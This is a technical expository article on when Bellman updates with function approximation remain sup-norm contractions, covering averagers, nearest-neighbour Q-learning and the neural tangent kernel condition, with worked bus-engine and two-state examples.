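# Sup-norm contraction of Bellman updates with function approximation, and what infinite-width theory predicts about practical value learning

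## Value learning, the sup-norm and the neural tangent kernel

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns to act by trying things and receiving a numerical reward. Much of reinforcement learning uses value learning, in which the agent estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run and picks the action with the highest estimate. It improves these estimates with an update that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, which replaces the value of an action with the reward it brings now plus the value of the best action available afterwards. If the problem is small enough for a table with one entry per situation and action, repeating this update is guaranteed to converge to the right values, because each round shrinks the largest remaining error by a fixed factor.

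Most problems of interest, including robotics and video games, are too large for a table of values, so practitioners store the values in a neural network and train it on past experience. There is then no general proof that the updates contract, and in some runs the value estimates grow far too large and ruin the agent's behaviour. Researchers can use neural tangent kernel theory, which dates from 2018 and describes very wide networks, to study when the updates do contract. Contraction may not help a real agent learn from less data.

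### An engine with two states

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) solves a problem small enough to check by hand. Each period, a maintenance manager sees whether a bus engine's mileage is low or high (the state, s) and either keeps or replaces the engine (the action, a). Keeping a low-mileage engine earns a reward of 1, and half the time the engine moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and leaves it in that state. Replacement costs 0.5 from either state and brings back a low-mileage engine. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward t periods away is multiplied by 0.9^t. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, and a policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state.

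The value function Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the optimal Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E averages over the possible next states. Applying the right-hand side to any guess Q, even a wrong one, gives a new guess TQ, and the operation T is called the Bellman backup. If the engine's four values all start at zero, repeated backups change them as follows.

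| State and action | Reward | Next state | After one backup | After two | Q∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | 1 | low or high, evenly | 1.00 | 1.54 | 5.34 |
| Low, replace | −0.5 | low | −0.50 | 0.40 | 4.31 |
| High, keep | 0.2 | high | 0.20 | 0.38 | 4.08 |
| High, replace | −0.5 | low | −0.50 | 0.40 | 4.31 |

The largest error falls from 5.34 to 4.81 after one backup and to 3.91 after two. A manager who then chooses the action with the higher value in each state already follows the optimal policy (keep at low mileage, replace at high), although all four values are still wrong by more than 3.6.

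### Why the exact backup contracts

The sup-norm of a function, written ‖f‖, is its largest absolute value over all state-action pairs, so the sup-norm distance between two value functions is the largest gap between them. A map is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most some factor below 1, called its modulus. A non-expansion is a map that never increases distances, so its factor may equal 1.

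The backup T is a contraction with modulus γ, and the proof takes a few lines. Apply T to two value functions Q₁ and Q₂ and subtract the results at some pair (s, a). The rewards cancel. What remains is γ times an average, over next states s′, of the difference between the maximum of Q₁ at s′ and the maximum of Q₂ at s′. Suppose the first maximum is the larger, and a₁ is the action that attains it. Then

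max Q₁(s′, ·) − max Q₂(s′, ·) ≤ Q₁(s′, a₁) − Q₂(s′, a₁) ≤ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

because a₁ can do no better than the best action under Q₂. The opposite case works the same way with the roles swapped. An average of numbers that never exceed a bound cannot exceed it either, and so

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give this argument for finite problems. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, proves the matching result for state values over all bounded functions, so it also covers continuous states such as a robot's joint angles. The largest gap is then taken over a continuum of states, most of which no agent will ever visit.

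By the Banach fixed-point theorem of 1922, a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, a point that it maps to itself, and repeating the map from any starting point converges there. A space is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Repeating the backup is called value iteration. It converges to the backup's fixed point, Q∗, and after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. Convergence slows as γ approaches 1. By Rawat's count, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 90 at 0.95 and 459 at 0.99.

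Q-learning is a sampled version of value iteration that does not need the transition probabilities. The agent takes an action a in state s, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves the entry Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). In a finite table this converges to Q∗ with probability one, provided that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step sizes α shrink at a suitable rate. The proof relies on the noise averaging out and on the contraction shrinking the remaining error. It also relies on the table, where updating one entry does not change the others.

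### What an error in Q costs

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier result by Bertsekas and showed that if no entry of Q is wrong by more than e, the greedy policy's return is at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the optimal return. The greedy policy takes an inferior action only if that action's estimate is at least as high as the best action's. Since each estimate is wrong by at most e, the true values of the two actions differ by at most 2e. The policy may make such a mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most 2e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2e/(1 − γ), which is 200e at γ = 0.99.

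The engine example attains the bound. Its two actions are closest in value at high mileage, where replacing the engine is worth 0.231 more than keeping it. If the estimate for keeping is too high by slightly more than half that gap, 0.1155, and the estimate for replacing is too low by the same amount, the greedy policy keeps the worn engine forever. It then collects 0.2 a period, for a discounted total of 2.0, while the optimal policy is worth 4.31. The loss of 2.31 is twenty times 0.1155, which is the factor the bound gives for γ = 0.9.

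No average of the errors gives this protection, because an average can be tiny while a single state-action pair is badly wrong. Taking the maximum over actions favors pairs whose values are too high, both when the agent acts and when it forms the next backup. A small sup-norm error guarantees a good policy, but a policy can also be good when the error is large. For example, adding 1,000 to every value changes no decision.

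Measuring e requires knowing Q∗, so Singh and Yee also give a bound based on how much one more backup would change the values. If no value would change by more than δ, then e is at most δ/(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.99 the loss is guaranteed only to be at most 20,000δ. They add that the bound assumes a good approximation, and that in 1994 there were few guarantees that learning would reach one.

### Networks, replay and the deadly triad

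A table cannot hold a separate entry for every state when states are continuous. Function approximation replaces the table with a function that has adjustable parameters θ. In deep reinforcement learning, the function is a neural network and θ is its weights. The network that estimates Q is called the critic. When actions are also continuous, as with motor torques, the agent cannot compare them one by one, so a second network, the actor, learns to output actions with high estimated Q-values.

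The agent records each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains the critic on random batches from it. The buffer distribution ρ is the probability with which each stored pair comes up for training. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, write the average update as

θ′ = θ + α · E[ (TQ(s, a) − Q(s, a)) · ∇Q(s, a) ]

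with pairs drawn from ρ. The gradient ∇Q(s, a) lists how strongly the output at (s, a) responds to each weight. The target TQ comes from the critic itself, so it moves whenever the critic does. The usual remedy is a target network, a delayed copy of the critic that computes the targets. Practitioners either refresh it every so many steps or let it trail the critic as a running average.

Function approximation lets value learning handle large state spaces. Bootstrapping, which builds one value estimate from another, lets the agent learn from single transitions without waiting for an episode to end. Off-policy learning, which uses data from one policy to learn about another, lets the agent reuse old experience and explore freely while it estimates the value of acting well. Combining all three can make the value estimates diverge, even in an example with two states, and researchers call this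 combination the deadly triad.

Problems start with state-action pairs missing from the buffer. Suppose the buffer has no example of replacing a high-mileage engine. A table would leave that pair's value at its initial estimate. A network will change it while training on other pairs, and no data will correct it. The maximum in the next backup may then select this value and pass its error on to every state that leads to a high-mileage engine. The buffer distribution's coverage is how fully it includes the pairs whose values matter.

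Rawat, following Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, explains that a backup followed by a least-squares fit is still a contraction when the task is to evaluate a fixed policy, the approximator is linear and the data come from that policy. The contraction is in a mean-squared distance weighted by how often the policy visits each state, not in the sup-norm. With off-policy data, the proof fails because the fit uses a different weighting from the one in which the backup contracts.

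### The neural tangent kernel

How far does training on one pair disturb another? Take a single step on the pair x, whose target exceeds its current value by δ. The weights move by αδ∇Q(x). To first order, the output at any other pair y changes by the gradient at y times that movement:

change in Q(y) ≈ α · δ · K(y, x), where K(y, x) = ∇Q(y) · ∇Q(x).

The inner product K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. In a table, each entry is its own parameter, so K is 1 between a pair and itself and 0 between different pairs. For a linear approximator with fixed features φ, K(y, x) is φ(y) · φ(x), which doesn't change during training, and the first-order formula is exact. If K is 1 between "high, keep" and itself but 0.8 between "high, keep" and "high, replace", a step that raises the value of keeping by 0.1 also raises the value of replacing by 0.08, even if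 no replacement has been observed. A kernel that falls off quickly with distance is local, meaning that an update changes only nearby values and the network behaves more like a table.

Averaging over the buffer gives the update of the whole value function:

new Q(y) ≈ Q(y) + α · Σ ρ(x) · K(y, x) · [TQ(x) − Q(x)], summed over all pairs x.

Achiam and colleagues point out that the triad appears here as separate factors, K for the function approximation, ρ for the off-policy data and TQ for the bootstrapping. They then derive a condition on K and ρ under which the update is a sup-norm contraction.

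In an ordinary network, K depends on the weights and so changes during training, and ρ changes as new data arrive, so each step applies a slightly different map. K stops changing in the infinite-width limit, where the number of units in each hidden layer grows without bound under the usual scaling of the initial weights. At initialization, K is a sum of contributions from very many units, so it converges to a fixed function that depends on the architecture and not on the particular draw of weights. During training, a given change in the output is spread over so many weights that each barely moves, and the gradients stay almost the same. In this lazy regime, the network behaves as a linear model whose features are its initial gradients.

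The lazy regime is convenient because results for linear approximators with a constant kernel carry over to the network. However, a lazy network learns no new features, whereas a critic of ordinary width may well learn them and so leave the regime. A constant kernel also does not guarantee contraction by itself, because large width keeps K from changing but does not make its entries between different pairs small.

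### Contraction and sample efficiency

If an update is a contraction, it has one fixed point, the values converge to it from any start, and the modulus bounds the number of updates needed to reach a given error. Sample efficiency is the return an agent reaches for a given number of steps in its environment, and the Banach theorem does not bound the number of such steps. On the engine problem, exact value iteration takes no steps in the environment, since the transition probabilities are known, and is guaranteed to bring the largest error below 0.0312 within 49 rounds. Rawat ran tabular Q-learning on the same problem, with the same backup and modulus, and after 40,000 sweeps through all four state-action pairs the average largest error over ten runs was still 0.0312. Much of that gap comes from the schedule of shrinking step sizes, a design choice that the modulus does not determine.

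For plain Q-learning in a table, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴. A variant that reduces the variance of the updates samples the same contraction, but the number it needs grows only as 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 100 times smaller at γ = 0.99.

With function approximation, convergence does not ensure accuracy either. In a model of economic growth with 100 states and 50 actions, Rawat alternated exact backups with a linear regression on polynomial and logarithmic features. The iteration converged, but its largest error was 1.65 and its policy matched the optimal one in 4% of states. With a feature that matched the true form of Q∗, the same algorithm reduced the error to below 0.0001.

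An agent can learn even when its updates are not contractions. Achiam and colleagues think the updates of commonly used neural critics are unlikely to be contractions, yet agents with such critics have learned to play video games and control robots.

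## Approximators that keep the sup-norm contraction

The exact backup shrinks the largest error by the factor γ. An approximator keeps the guarantee if storing the result does not enlarge the error by more than the backup shrank it. In the easiest scheme to analyse, each round computes the backup TQ and then applies a fitting map M, such as averaging neighbouring values or least-squares regression, to get a function that the approximator can represent. One round therefore takes Q to M(TQ). A neural critic takes small gradient steps and never completes the fit, so it needs a separate condition on its neural tangent kernel.

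### The row-sum criterion

Suppose M is linear, so that each fitted value is a weighted sum of the targets:

(Mf)(x) = Σ m(x, y) · f(y), summed over all pairs y.

Take two sets of targets, f and g, that differ by at most d at any pair. Their fitted values at x differ by at most d · Σ |m(x, y)|, which is d times the absolute row sum of M at x. The difference reaches this limit if f exceeds g by d wherever the weight is positive and falls short of g by d wherever it is negative. The most that M can stretch a sup-norm distance is therefore its largest absolute row sum, written ‖M‖. Since T multiplies distances by at most γ,

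‖MTQ₁ − MTQ₂‖ ≤ γ · ‖M‖ · ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

and the combined update contracts whenever γ‖M‖ is below 1. At γ = 0.99 the row sums must stay below about 1.01.

A linear fit that reproduces constant functions has weights that add up to 1 in each row, so its absolute row sum is 1 if no weight is negative and more than 1 otherwise. An example is the straight line through two targets, f(0) and f(1), at positions 0 and 1. Midway between them, each target has a weight of ½, and the absolute row sum is 1. At position 2, the line's value is 2f(1) − f(0). The absolute values of these weights add up to 3, so errors of 0.1 in the targets can become an error of 0.3.

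The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. An update with γ‖M‖ above 1 may still converge, because the errors from a backup need not combine with the weights to produce the worst-case amplification.

### Two states and a diverging fit

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1994) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The approximator has one parameter θ and gives state 1 the value θ and state 2 the value 2θ, so it represents the true values exactly at θ = 0.

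Least squares with equal weight on both states picks the θ′ that minimizes (θ′ − y₁)² + (2θ′ − y₂)², where y₁ and y₂ are the targets. The solution is θ′ = (y₁ + 2y₂)/5. The fitted value of state 1 has row sum 3/5 and that of state 2 has row sum 6/5, so ‖M‖ = 6/5. Both targets equal γ · 2θ, because both states lead to state 2, and so

θ′ = (2γθ + 4γθ)/5 = 1.2γθ.

From any start other than zero, the values diverge if γ exceeds 5/6, the point at which the criterion stops guaranteeing contraction. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 1, the values are 1 and 2, and the backup sets both targets to 1.8. The fit cannot give both states the value 1.8, so it gives them 1.08 and 2.16. The backup cut the largest error from 2 to 1.8, but the fit raised it to 2.16. The next backup uses only the value of state 2, which the fit set too high. After 100 rounds, θ is about 2,200.

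Convergence depends on how the fit weights the states as well as on the features. An agent following this chain stays in state 2 after the first step, and fitting only state 2 gives θ′ = γθ, which converges. Fitting only state 1 gives θ′ = 2γθ, which diverges when γ > ½. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that Q-learning can also diverge on this example.

### Averagers

Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a class of approximators that includes k-nearest-neighbour. These approximators, called averagers, compute each fitted value as a weighted sum of the targets, with non-negative weights that total at most 1. Each absolute row sum of M is therefore at most 1, so M is a non-expansion in the sup norm and the combined update keeps the modulus γ of the exact backup.

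| Fitting method | Fitted value at x | Largest absolute row sum |
|---|---|---|
| k nearest neighbours | mean of the k closest targets | 1 |
| Kernel averaging | mean of all targets, weighted by closeness to x | 1 |
| Interpolation on a grid | weighted mean of the targets at surrounding grid points | 1 |
| State aggregation | mean of the targets in x's group | 1 |
| Least squares with values θ and 2θ | multiple of one parameter | 6/5 |
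| Line through two points, one step beyond them | 2f(1) − f(0) | 3 |

Gordon observed that an approximate algorithm of this kind is an exact algorithm for a different environment. In the bus engine problem, suppose the approximator ignores mileage and stores one value for keeping the engine and one for replacing it, each the mean of the low-mileage and high-mileage targets. Averaging the targets has the same effect as redrawing the mileage at random at the start of every period. In that altered problem, keeping the engine earns 0.6 a period on average. Value iteration converges, with modulus 0.9, to 6 for keeping and 4.9 for replacing. The greedy policy therefore never replaces a worn engine, which loses 2.31 in the real problem.

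How far the fixed point of the combined update lies from Q∗ depends on how much the fit distorts Q∗ itself. If q is that fixed point, then

Q∗ − q = (Q∗ − MQ∗) + M(TQ∗ − Tq),

and taking sup-norms gives ‖Q∗ − q‖ ≤ ‖Q∗ − MQ∗‖/(1 − γ). Pooling the two mileages moves the optimal values of keeping the engine by 0.63, so the bound is 6.3. The actual error is 1.92. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove a similar bound for state aggregation and show that the worst case can occur.

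They also allow row sums slightly above 1, as long as γ times the row sum stays below 1, and apply this to localized basis functions, which are bumps of height 1 centred on chosen states. The fit matches the backup exactly at the centres. Their condition implies that the other bumps together can add no more than (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of a bump's height at its centre, which is about 5% at γ = 0.9 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99. Gaussian bumps on a line that are narrow enough for γ = 0.99 leave large dips. If all their coefficients equal 1, the function falls below 0.45 midway between centres. Kernel averaging avoids the dips by dividing by the sum of the bumps.

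Tsitsiklis and Van Roy tried state aggregation on Tetris. They grouped board positions by two features, the height of the wall and the number of holes in it, and used γ = 0.9999, so the error bound multiplies any variation within a group by 10,000. A player with a hand-written evaluation of the same features cleared 31 rows a game on average. Value iteration on positions that this player had visited produced a player that cleared about 32, while value iteration on randomly generated walls produced one that cleared 11. The convergence theorem covers both runs, and the threefold difference in score came from the choice of training states.

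### When the data change with the policy

The theorem assumes that the fitting map stays fixed. Gordon's *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where it changes, using Sarsa, an online relative of Q-learning that learns from trajectories of its current policy. The agent chooses between an upper and a lower path. State aggregation forces the last steps of the two paths to share one learned cost, although the upper step costs 1 and the lower step costs 2. The shared estimate falls while the upper path looks better, because the agent takes the upper step more often, and rises while the lower path looks better. The two paths always have the same backed-up value at the start, so each looks better infinitely often and the estimate never settles, even with smaller learning rates. The values do stay in a bounded region around Q∗, and they converge if the agent explores with a fixed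 policy.

Gordon also treats updates that change the values of some pairs faster than others, as happens when some pairs appear more often in the data. State aggregation still gives a contraction if the weighting is fixed and the steps are small, but its modulus is 1 − b(1 − γ), where b is the effective step size of the least-updated pair. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.001, the modulus is 0.99999.

### Nearest-neighbour Q-learning

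In a continuous state space, an agent may never see the same state twice. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, address this by combining Q-learning with averaging. They lay a grid of points over the state space so that every state lies within a distance h of some point, and store one value per grid point and action. The value at any other state is an average over the grid points within h, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The backup combined with this averaging is a contraction with modulus γ. The algorithm learns from a single run of experience under any policy that keeps trying every action in every region.

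The covering time L is a bound on the expected number of steps before the agent has tried every action near every grid point. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples the algorithm needs to bring the sup-norm error below ε grows as L/(ε³(1 − γ)⁷). In a well-behaved problem with d state dimensions, a purely random policy has a covering time of order 1/ε^d, so the number of samples grows as 1/ε^(d+3). Halving the error then takes 64 times as many samples with three dimensions and about a million times as many with 17.

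This growth comes mainly from the generality of the problem, not from averaging. Shah and Xie also prove a lower bound of order 1/ε^(d+2) on the number of samples needed to learn Q∗ to within ε, whatever the policy. They assume only that rewards and transition probabilities change at a limited rate as the state varies. A method that needs far fewer samples in many dimensions has to exploit some further structure of the problem.

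### Wang's reconstruction and compression

*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, August 2026) describes an algorithm that stores a coefficient for each element of a latent set, which may be a grid, a continuous space or the neurons of a network layer. A reconstruction map Φ computes the value of a state-action pair as a weighted sum of the coefficients, with non-negative weights that sum to at most 1. A compression map C turns a value function back into coefficients, each a weighted average of the values at the state-action pairs in the data. One round takes the coefficients θ to CTΦθ, where T is the Bellman operator. Both C and Φ are non-expansions in the sup norm and T contracts with modulus γ, so the round also contracts with modulus γ.

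The sampled version of the update is simple. When the agent observes a pair z and computes the target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), every coefficient moves by

θ(ℓ) ← θ(ℓ) + α · κ(ℓ, z) · [y − θ(ℓ)],

where κ(ℓ, z), between 0 and 1, is the relevance of z to coefficient ℓ. Ordinary Q-learning with linear features compares the target with the prediction Q(z) and adjusts all coefficients in response to that one error. Wang's update compares the target with each coefficient separately. With small enough steps, each new coefficient is a weighted mean of the old one and the target, so the coefficients cannot blow up. Wang also analyses a normalized version, which divides κ by its running average over the data so that coefficients with little relevant data do not lag behind.

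Wang proves that the largest error in the coefficients after n steps is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. The data may come from a single trajectory, but the agent must follow a fixed policy whose state distribution converges at a uniform rate from any starting state. The error bound depends on the size of the latent set only through its logarithm. It grows as √(log J) with J coefficients, and as √d with a d-dimensional latent space. Halving this error takes about four times as many steps in any dimension, whereas Shah and Xie's guarantee requires 2^(d+3) times as many.

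However, this error is the distance to the fixed point of the compressed update. That fixed point lies within ‖Q∗ − ΦCQ∗‖/(1 − γ) of Q∗, by the argument given above for averagers, and collecting more data does not bring it closer. A finer latent set can, but it can also worsen the error bound. The leading error term in Wang's bound for the normalized version is proportional to 1/c, where c is the smallest average relevance of the data to any coefficient. If the data are spread evenly over d dimensions and each coefficient responds to a region half as wide, c falls by a factor of 2^d, and the bound requires 4^d times as many steps for the same accuracy. The dependence on dimension therefore returns unless a small latent set already represents Q∗ well.

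Wang's second application is a pretrained network, which might supply such a set. The algorithm trains only the output weights, one for each neuron in the last hidden layer. A neuron's relevance κ is its activation divided by the largest activation of any neuron. If activations are non-negative and every neuron is active on some minimum share of the data, the contraction and the 1/√n rate hold at any width.

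Wang further shows that neurons with nearly identical activations count as one in the bound, so a wide layer with few distinct activation patterns has the statistical complexity of a narrow one. This refinement tightens the bound only slightly, because the natural logarithm of the width is just 11.5 even for 100,000 neurons, and the theorem merges two neurons only if their normalized activations differ by less than 1/n on every input.

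### What averaging gives up

An averager never predicts a value above its largest target (or above zero, if its weights sum to less than 1 and every target is negative), so the maximum over actions in the next backup cannot select a value higher than anything in the targets. This bound also rules out extrapolation. If a robot's buffer contains speeds up to 2 metres a second and the value rises steadily with speed, a nearest-neighbour critic assigns 3 metres a second roughly the value of 2, whereas a regression or a network may continue the trend, rightly or wrongly. According to lcalem's (2019) study notes on Sutton and Barto's textbook, methods without extrapolation have stability guarantees but are less popular than neural networks.

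Averaging can also move the estimate away from a Q∗ that the approximator can represent. Wang's update removes the divergence in the two-state example. If the two values are written as w/2 and w, so that no weight exceeds 1, both targets are γw, and so is any average of them. The update therefore shrinks w to zero at any γ below 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of −0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, the true values are 1 and 2, which w = 2 represents exactly. When the states are equally weighted in the data, Wang's compression gives the targets weights of 1/3 and 2/3. At w = 2, the targets are 1 and 2 and their weighted average is 1.67, so w falls. It converges to −1.33, where the estimated values are −0.67 and −1.33. Least squares has its fixed point at the true values, but any deviation from them grows by 8% a round.

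Using one coefficient for two states is an extreme case, and a separate coefficient for each state would remove the error, but the frozen network has a similar problem. Its reconstruction averages over all the neurons and divides by the largest activation. If the typical activation is a tenth of the largest and every coefficient equals 1, the output is only about 0.1, so the network underestimates even a constant value function unless its neurons are active close to their maximum. Wang's theorems do not establish how large this representation error is, and the paper's main text has no experiments that measure it for a real network.

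In *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, Szepesvari and Munos consider it unrealistic and unnecessary to require a good approximation at every state. They instead bound the error in weighted norms, which average it over a chosen distribution of states.

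## The kernel condition for gradient-based Q-learning

Achiam and colleagues proved that when a critic takes single gradient steps instead of completing a fit, the update is still a sup-norm contraction if each state-action pair's own update changes its value far more than the updates at all other pairs combined. Their proof assumes a constant kernel, as in a linear model or an infinitely wide network.

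### The update in matrix form

The formula given earlier for the update of the whole value function is the first-order part of a Taylor expansion in the weights. It leaves out squared terms, which grow with the square of the change in the weights. If there are finitely many pairs, Q is a vector with one entry per pair, and this leading-order update becomes

Q′ = Q + α K D (TQ − Q).

K is the matrix of kernel entries and D is the diagonal matrix of buffer probabilities ρ. As before, K represents the function approximation, D the off-policy data, and T the bootstrapping.

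Without K and D, the update is Q + α(TQ − Q), which moves every entry of a table partway toward its target. Its modulus is 1 − α(1 − γ) for α between 0 and 1. Restoring D raises the modulus to 1 − α(1 − γ)ρ_min, where ρ_min is the probability of the rarest pair, as in Gordon's result on uneven updates. The update still contracts if the buffer contains every pair and α is not too large. Only K can make one pair's correction increase another pair's error.

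### Bounding the difference of two updates

Take two value functions Q₁ and Q₂ at sup-norm distance d. Let e = Q₁ − Q₂ be their difference and b = TQ₁ − TQ₂ the difference of their targets. No entry of e exceeds d in size, and no entry of b exceeds γd, because T contracts with modulus γ. After one update, the difference at pair x is

e′(x) = e(x) + α Σ K(x, y) ρ(y) [b(y) − e(y)], summed over all pairs y.

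The terms that involve only x itself are

[1 − αK(x, x)ρ(x)] · e(x) + αK(x, x)ρ(x) · b(x).

If αK(x, x)ρ(x) is below 1, neither coefficient is negative, and these terms add up to at most [1 − α(1 − γ)K(x, x)ρ(x)] · d.

Each other pair y contributes αK(x, y)ρ(y)[b(y) − e(y)]. The bracket can be as large as (1 + γ)d, which happens when e(y) is −d and b(y) is +γd. Adding the two parts and taking the worst row gives the modulus

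β = max over x of { 1 − α(1 − γ)K(x, x)ρ(x) + α(1 + γ) Σ |K(x, y)|ρ(y) },

where the sum now leaves out y = x. The update is therefore a contraction if, for every pair x,

αK(x, x)ρ(x) < 1 and

(1 + γ) Σ |K(x, y)|ρ(y) < (1 − γ)K(x, x)ρ(x).

The second inequality is hard to satisfy because of the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Correcting the value at x reduces its error only in proportion to 1 − γ, because the target may move with the value. A correction at another pair can push the value at x in the wrong direction in proportion to 1 + γ.

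The first inequality limits the step size. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give an example with one state, one action and a single feature equal to 10, so K is 100. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 50 + 45 = −4, and the estimate diverges. A smaller step size prevents the divergence. The second inequality does not contain α, so changing the step size cannot make a kernel satisfy it.

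Achiam and colleagues write the second inequality with "less than or equal", but the theorem needs the strict inequality. At equality, β is 1 and the proof shows only that the update is a non-expansion. For example, if K is diagonal and the buffer lacks one state-action pair, both sides are zero in that pair's row, so the non-strict condition holds there even though the pair's value never changes.

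### How small the off-diagonal entries must be

Dividing the second inequality by 1 + γ shows that the weighted sum of the off-diagonal entries must stay below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the diagonal term. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 1/199. The table gives the limits for equally sampled pairs whose diagonal entries are all 1.

| γ | Limit on the sum of a row's off-diagonal entries | Limit on their average with 1,000 pairs |
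|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0526 | 0.000053 |
| 0.95 | 0.0256 | 0.000026 |
| 0.99 | 0.00503 | 0.0000050 |
| 0.999 | 0.00050 | 0.00000050 |

With two pairs, the single off-diagonal entry must be below 0.0526 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.00503 at γ = 0.99. In the bus engine example, the entry linking keeping and replacing a high-mileage engine was 0.8, which is 15 times the limit for its whole row at γ = 0.9.

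Uneven sampling tightens the limit further, because a rarely sampled pair gets few corrections directly and many from its neighbours. If the buffer draws one pair 90% of the time and the other 10%, the entry between them must be below 0.00056 at γ = 0.99. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022), a paper on critics with Fourier features, takes the theorem to imply that small off-diagonal terms are sufficient for convergence when γ is between 0.99 and 0.999. That is correct, but the off-diagonal terms in each row must sum to less than 0.5% of the diagonal entry at γ = 0.99 and 0.05% at γ = 0.999.

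If the condition holds only narrowly, the contraction is slow. For two equally sampled pairs with α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the modulus is 0.995 when the off-diagonal kernel entry is zero, which guarantees that the error halves within 139 updates. An entry of 0.004 still meets the condition, but it raises the modulus to about 0.999, and the error is then guaranteed to halve only within 680 updates.

Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive" and doubt that this kind of analysis can explain why value learning with linear approximators succeeds in typical use.

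### A critic that is in effect a table

The condition also restricts the size of the approximator, because it requires K to be invertible. In each row of the matrix KD, the diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the others. For any nonzero vector v, in the row where v is largest in absolute value, the diagonal term of KDv is too large for the other terms to cancel, so KDv is nonzero. KD is therefore invertible, and so is K.

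For a linear approximator with m features, K is the product of the feature matrix and its transpose, so its rank is at most m. K can therefore be invertible only if there are at least as many features as state-action pairs. Such a model can set the value of each pair independently, as a table can, and because the off-diagonal entries of K are small, updating one pair changes the others only slightly. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the condition effectively removes function approximation from the deadly triad.

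The same count applies to a neural network, with weights in place of features. A critic with five inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units has 67,585 weights. A grid with ten values for each input has 100,000 state-action pairs, so K is singular on that grid and the condition must fail.

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, had earlier proved convergence for linear Q-learning by restricting the data instead. In the corrected version of their theorem, the average squared features of the actions the agent takes must be more than 2γ² times those of the greedy actions, in every direction and for every possible weight vector. If the features have the same length for all actions, this is impossible once γ reaches 0.71. Tabular features all have the same length, so the theorem doesn't cover tabular Q-learning at γ = 0.9, although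 that algorithm converges. Melo and colleagues expect practical problems to meet their condition only rarely.

An invertible K does not guarantee convergence. In the two-state example from the previous section, the approximator gives the states the values θ and 2θ. Suppose each state also has a feature of its own, with squared value 0.1. The model then has three weights for two states and can represent any values. K has diagonal entries 1.1 and 4.1 and off-diagonal entry 2. With equal sampling and γ = 0.9, the values still diverge at every step size. At α = 0.3, the error grows by about 2% per update.

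Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, treat the general case for evaluating a fixed policy. They explain why this update can diverge even when the feature vectors of all pairs are linearly independent, and prove that small enough steps converge when the vectors are orthogonal, which makes K diagonal. For wide networks, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, rely on the invertibility of the infinite-width kernel of a ReLU network, which is a weaker property than the dominance that the contraction proof needs.

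The two-state example diverges because its targets move at every step. If a target network holds them fixed for 300 steps at α = 0.3, the critic almost reaches them, because K is invertible. Each refresh then acts like a nearly exact backup, with a modulus of at most 0.92. The kernel condition does not cover this case, since Achiam and colleagues analyse an update without a target network. The method works only if the buffer contains every state-action pair and there are enough steps between refreshes for the slowest direction of K to converge.

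### Sufficient but not necessary

The proof allows for every neighbour pushing in the worst direction at once, which many environments rule out. Suppose there are two states, each with one action that leads back to the same state. Both pairs are sampled equally, K has diagonal entries of 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.5, and γ = 0.9. The off-diagonal entry is almost ten times the limit, and at α = 1 the formula gives β = 1.425, so the theorem does not guarantee contraction. But each state's target moves with its own value, so b(y) = γe(y), and b(y) − e(y) has size (1 − γ)|e(y)| instead of the assumed (1 + γ)d. The actual modulus is 0.975, and the update contracts for any off-diagonal entry between −1 and 1.

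Now let the second state lead to the first and keep everything else the same. If Q₁ exceeds Q₂ by 1 at the first state and falls short of it by 1 at the second, one update increases the largest difference to 1.425, the most the bound allows. The update is therefore not a sup-norm contraction, but repeated updates still converge. The largest difference peaks at 1.93 after five updates and eventually shrinks by about 7.5% per update.

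The two environments show two separate ways in which the condition is conservative. It has to cover every environment with the same K and ρ, and it requires the largest error to shrink at every step. If K has no negative entries, some one-action environment attains β, so a better bound would need information about the environment.

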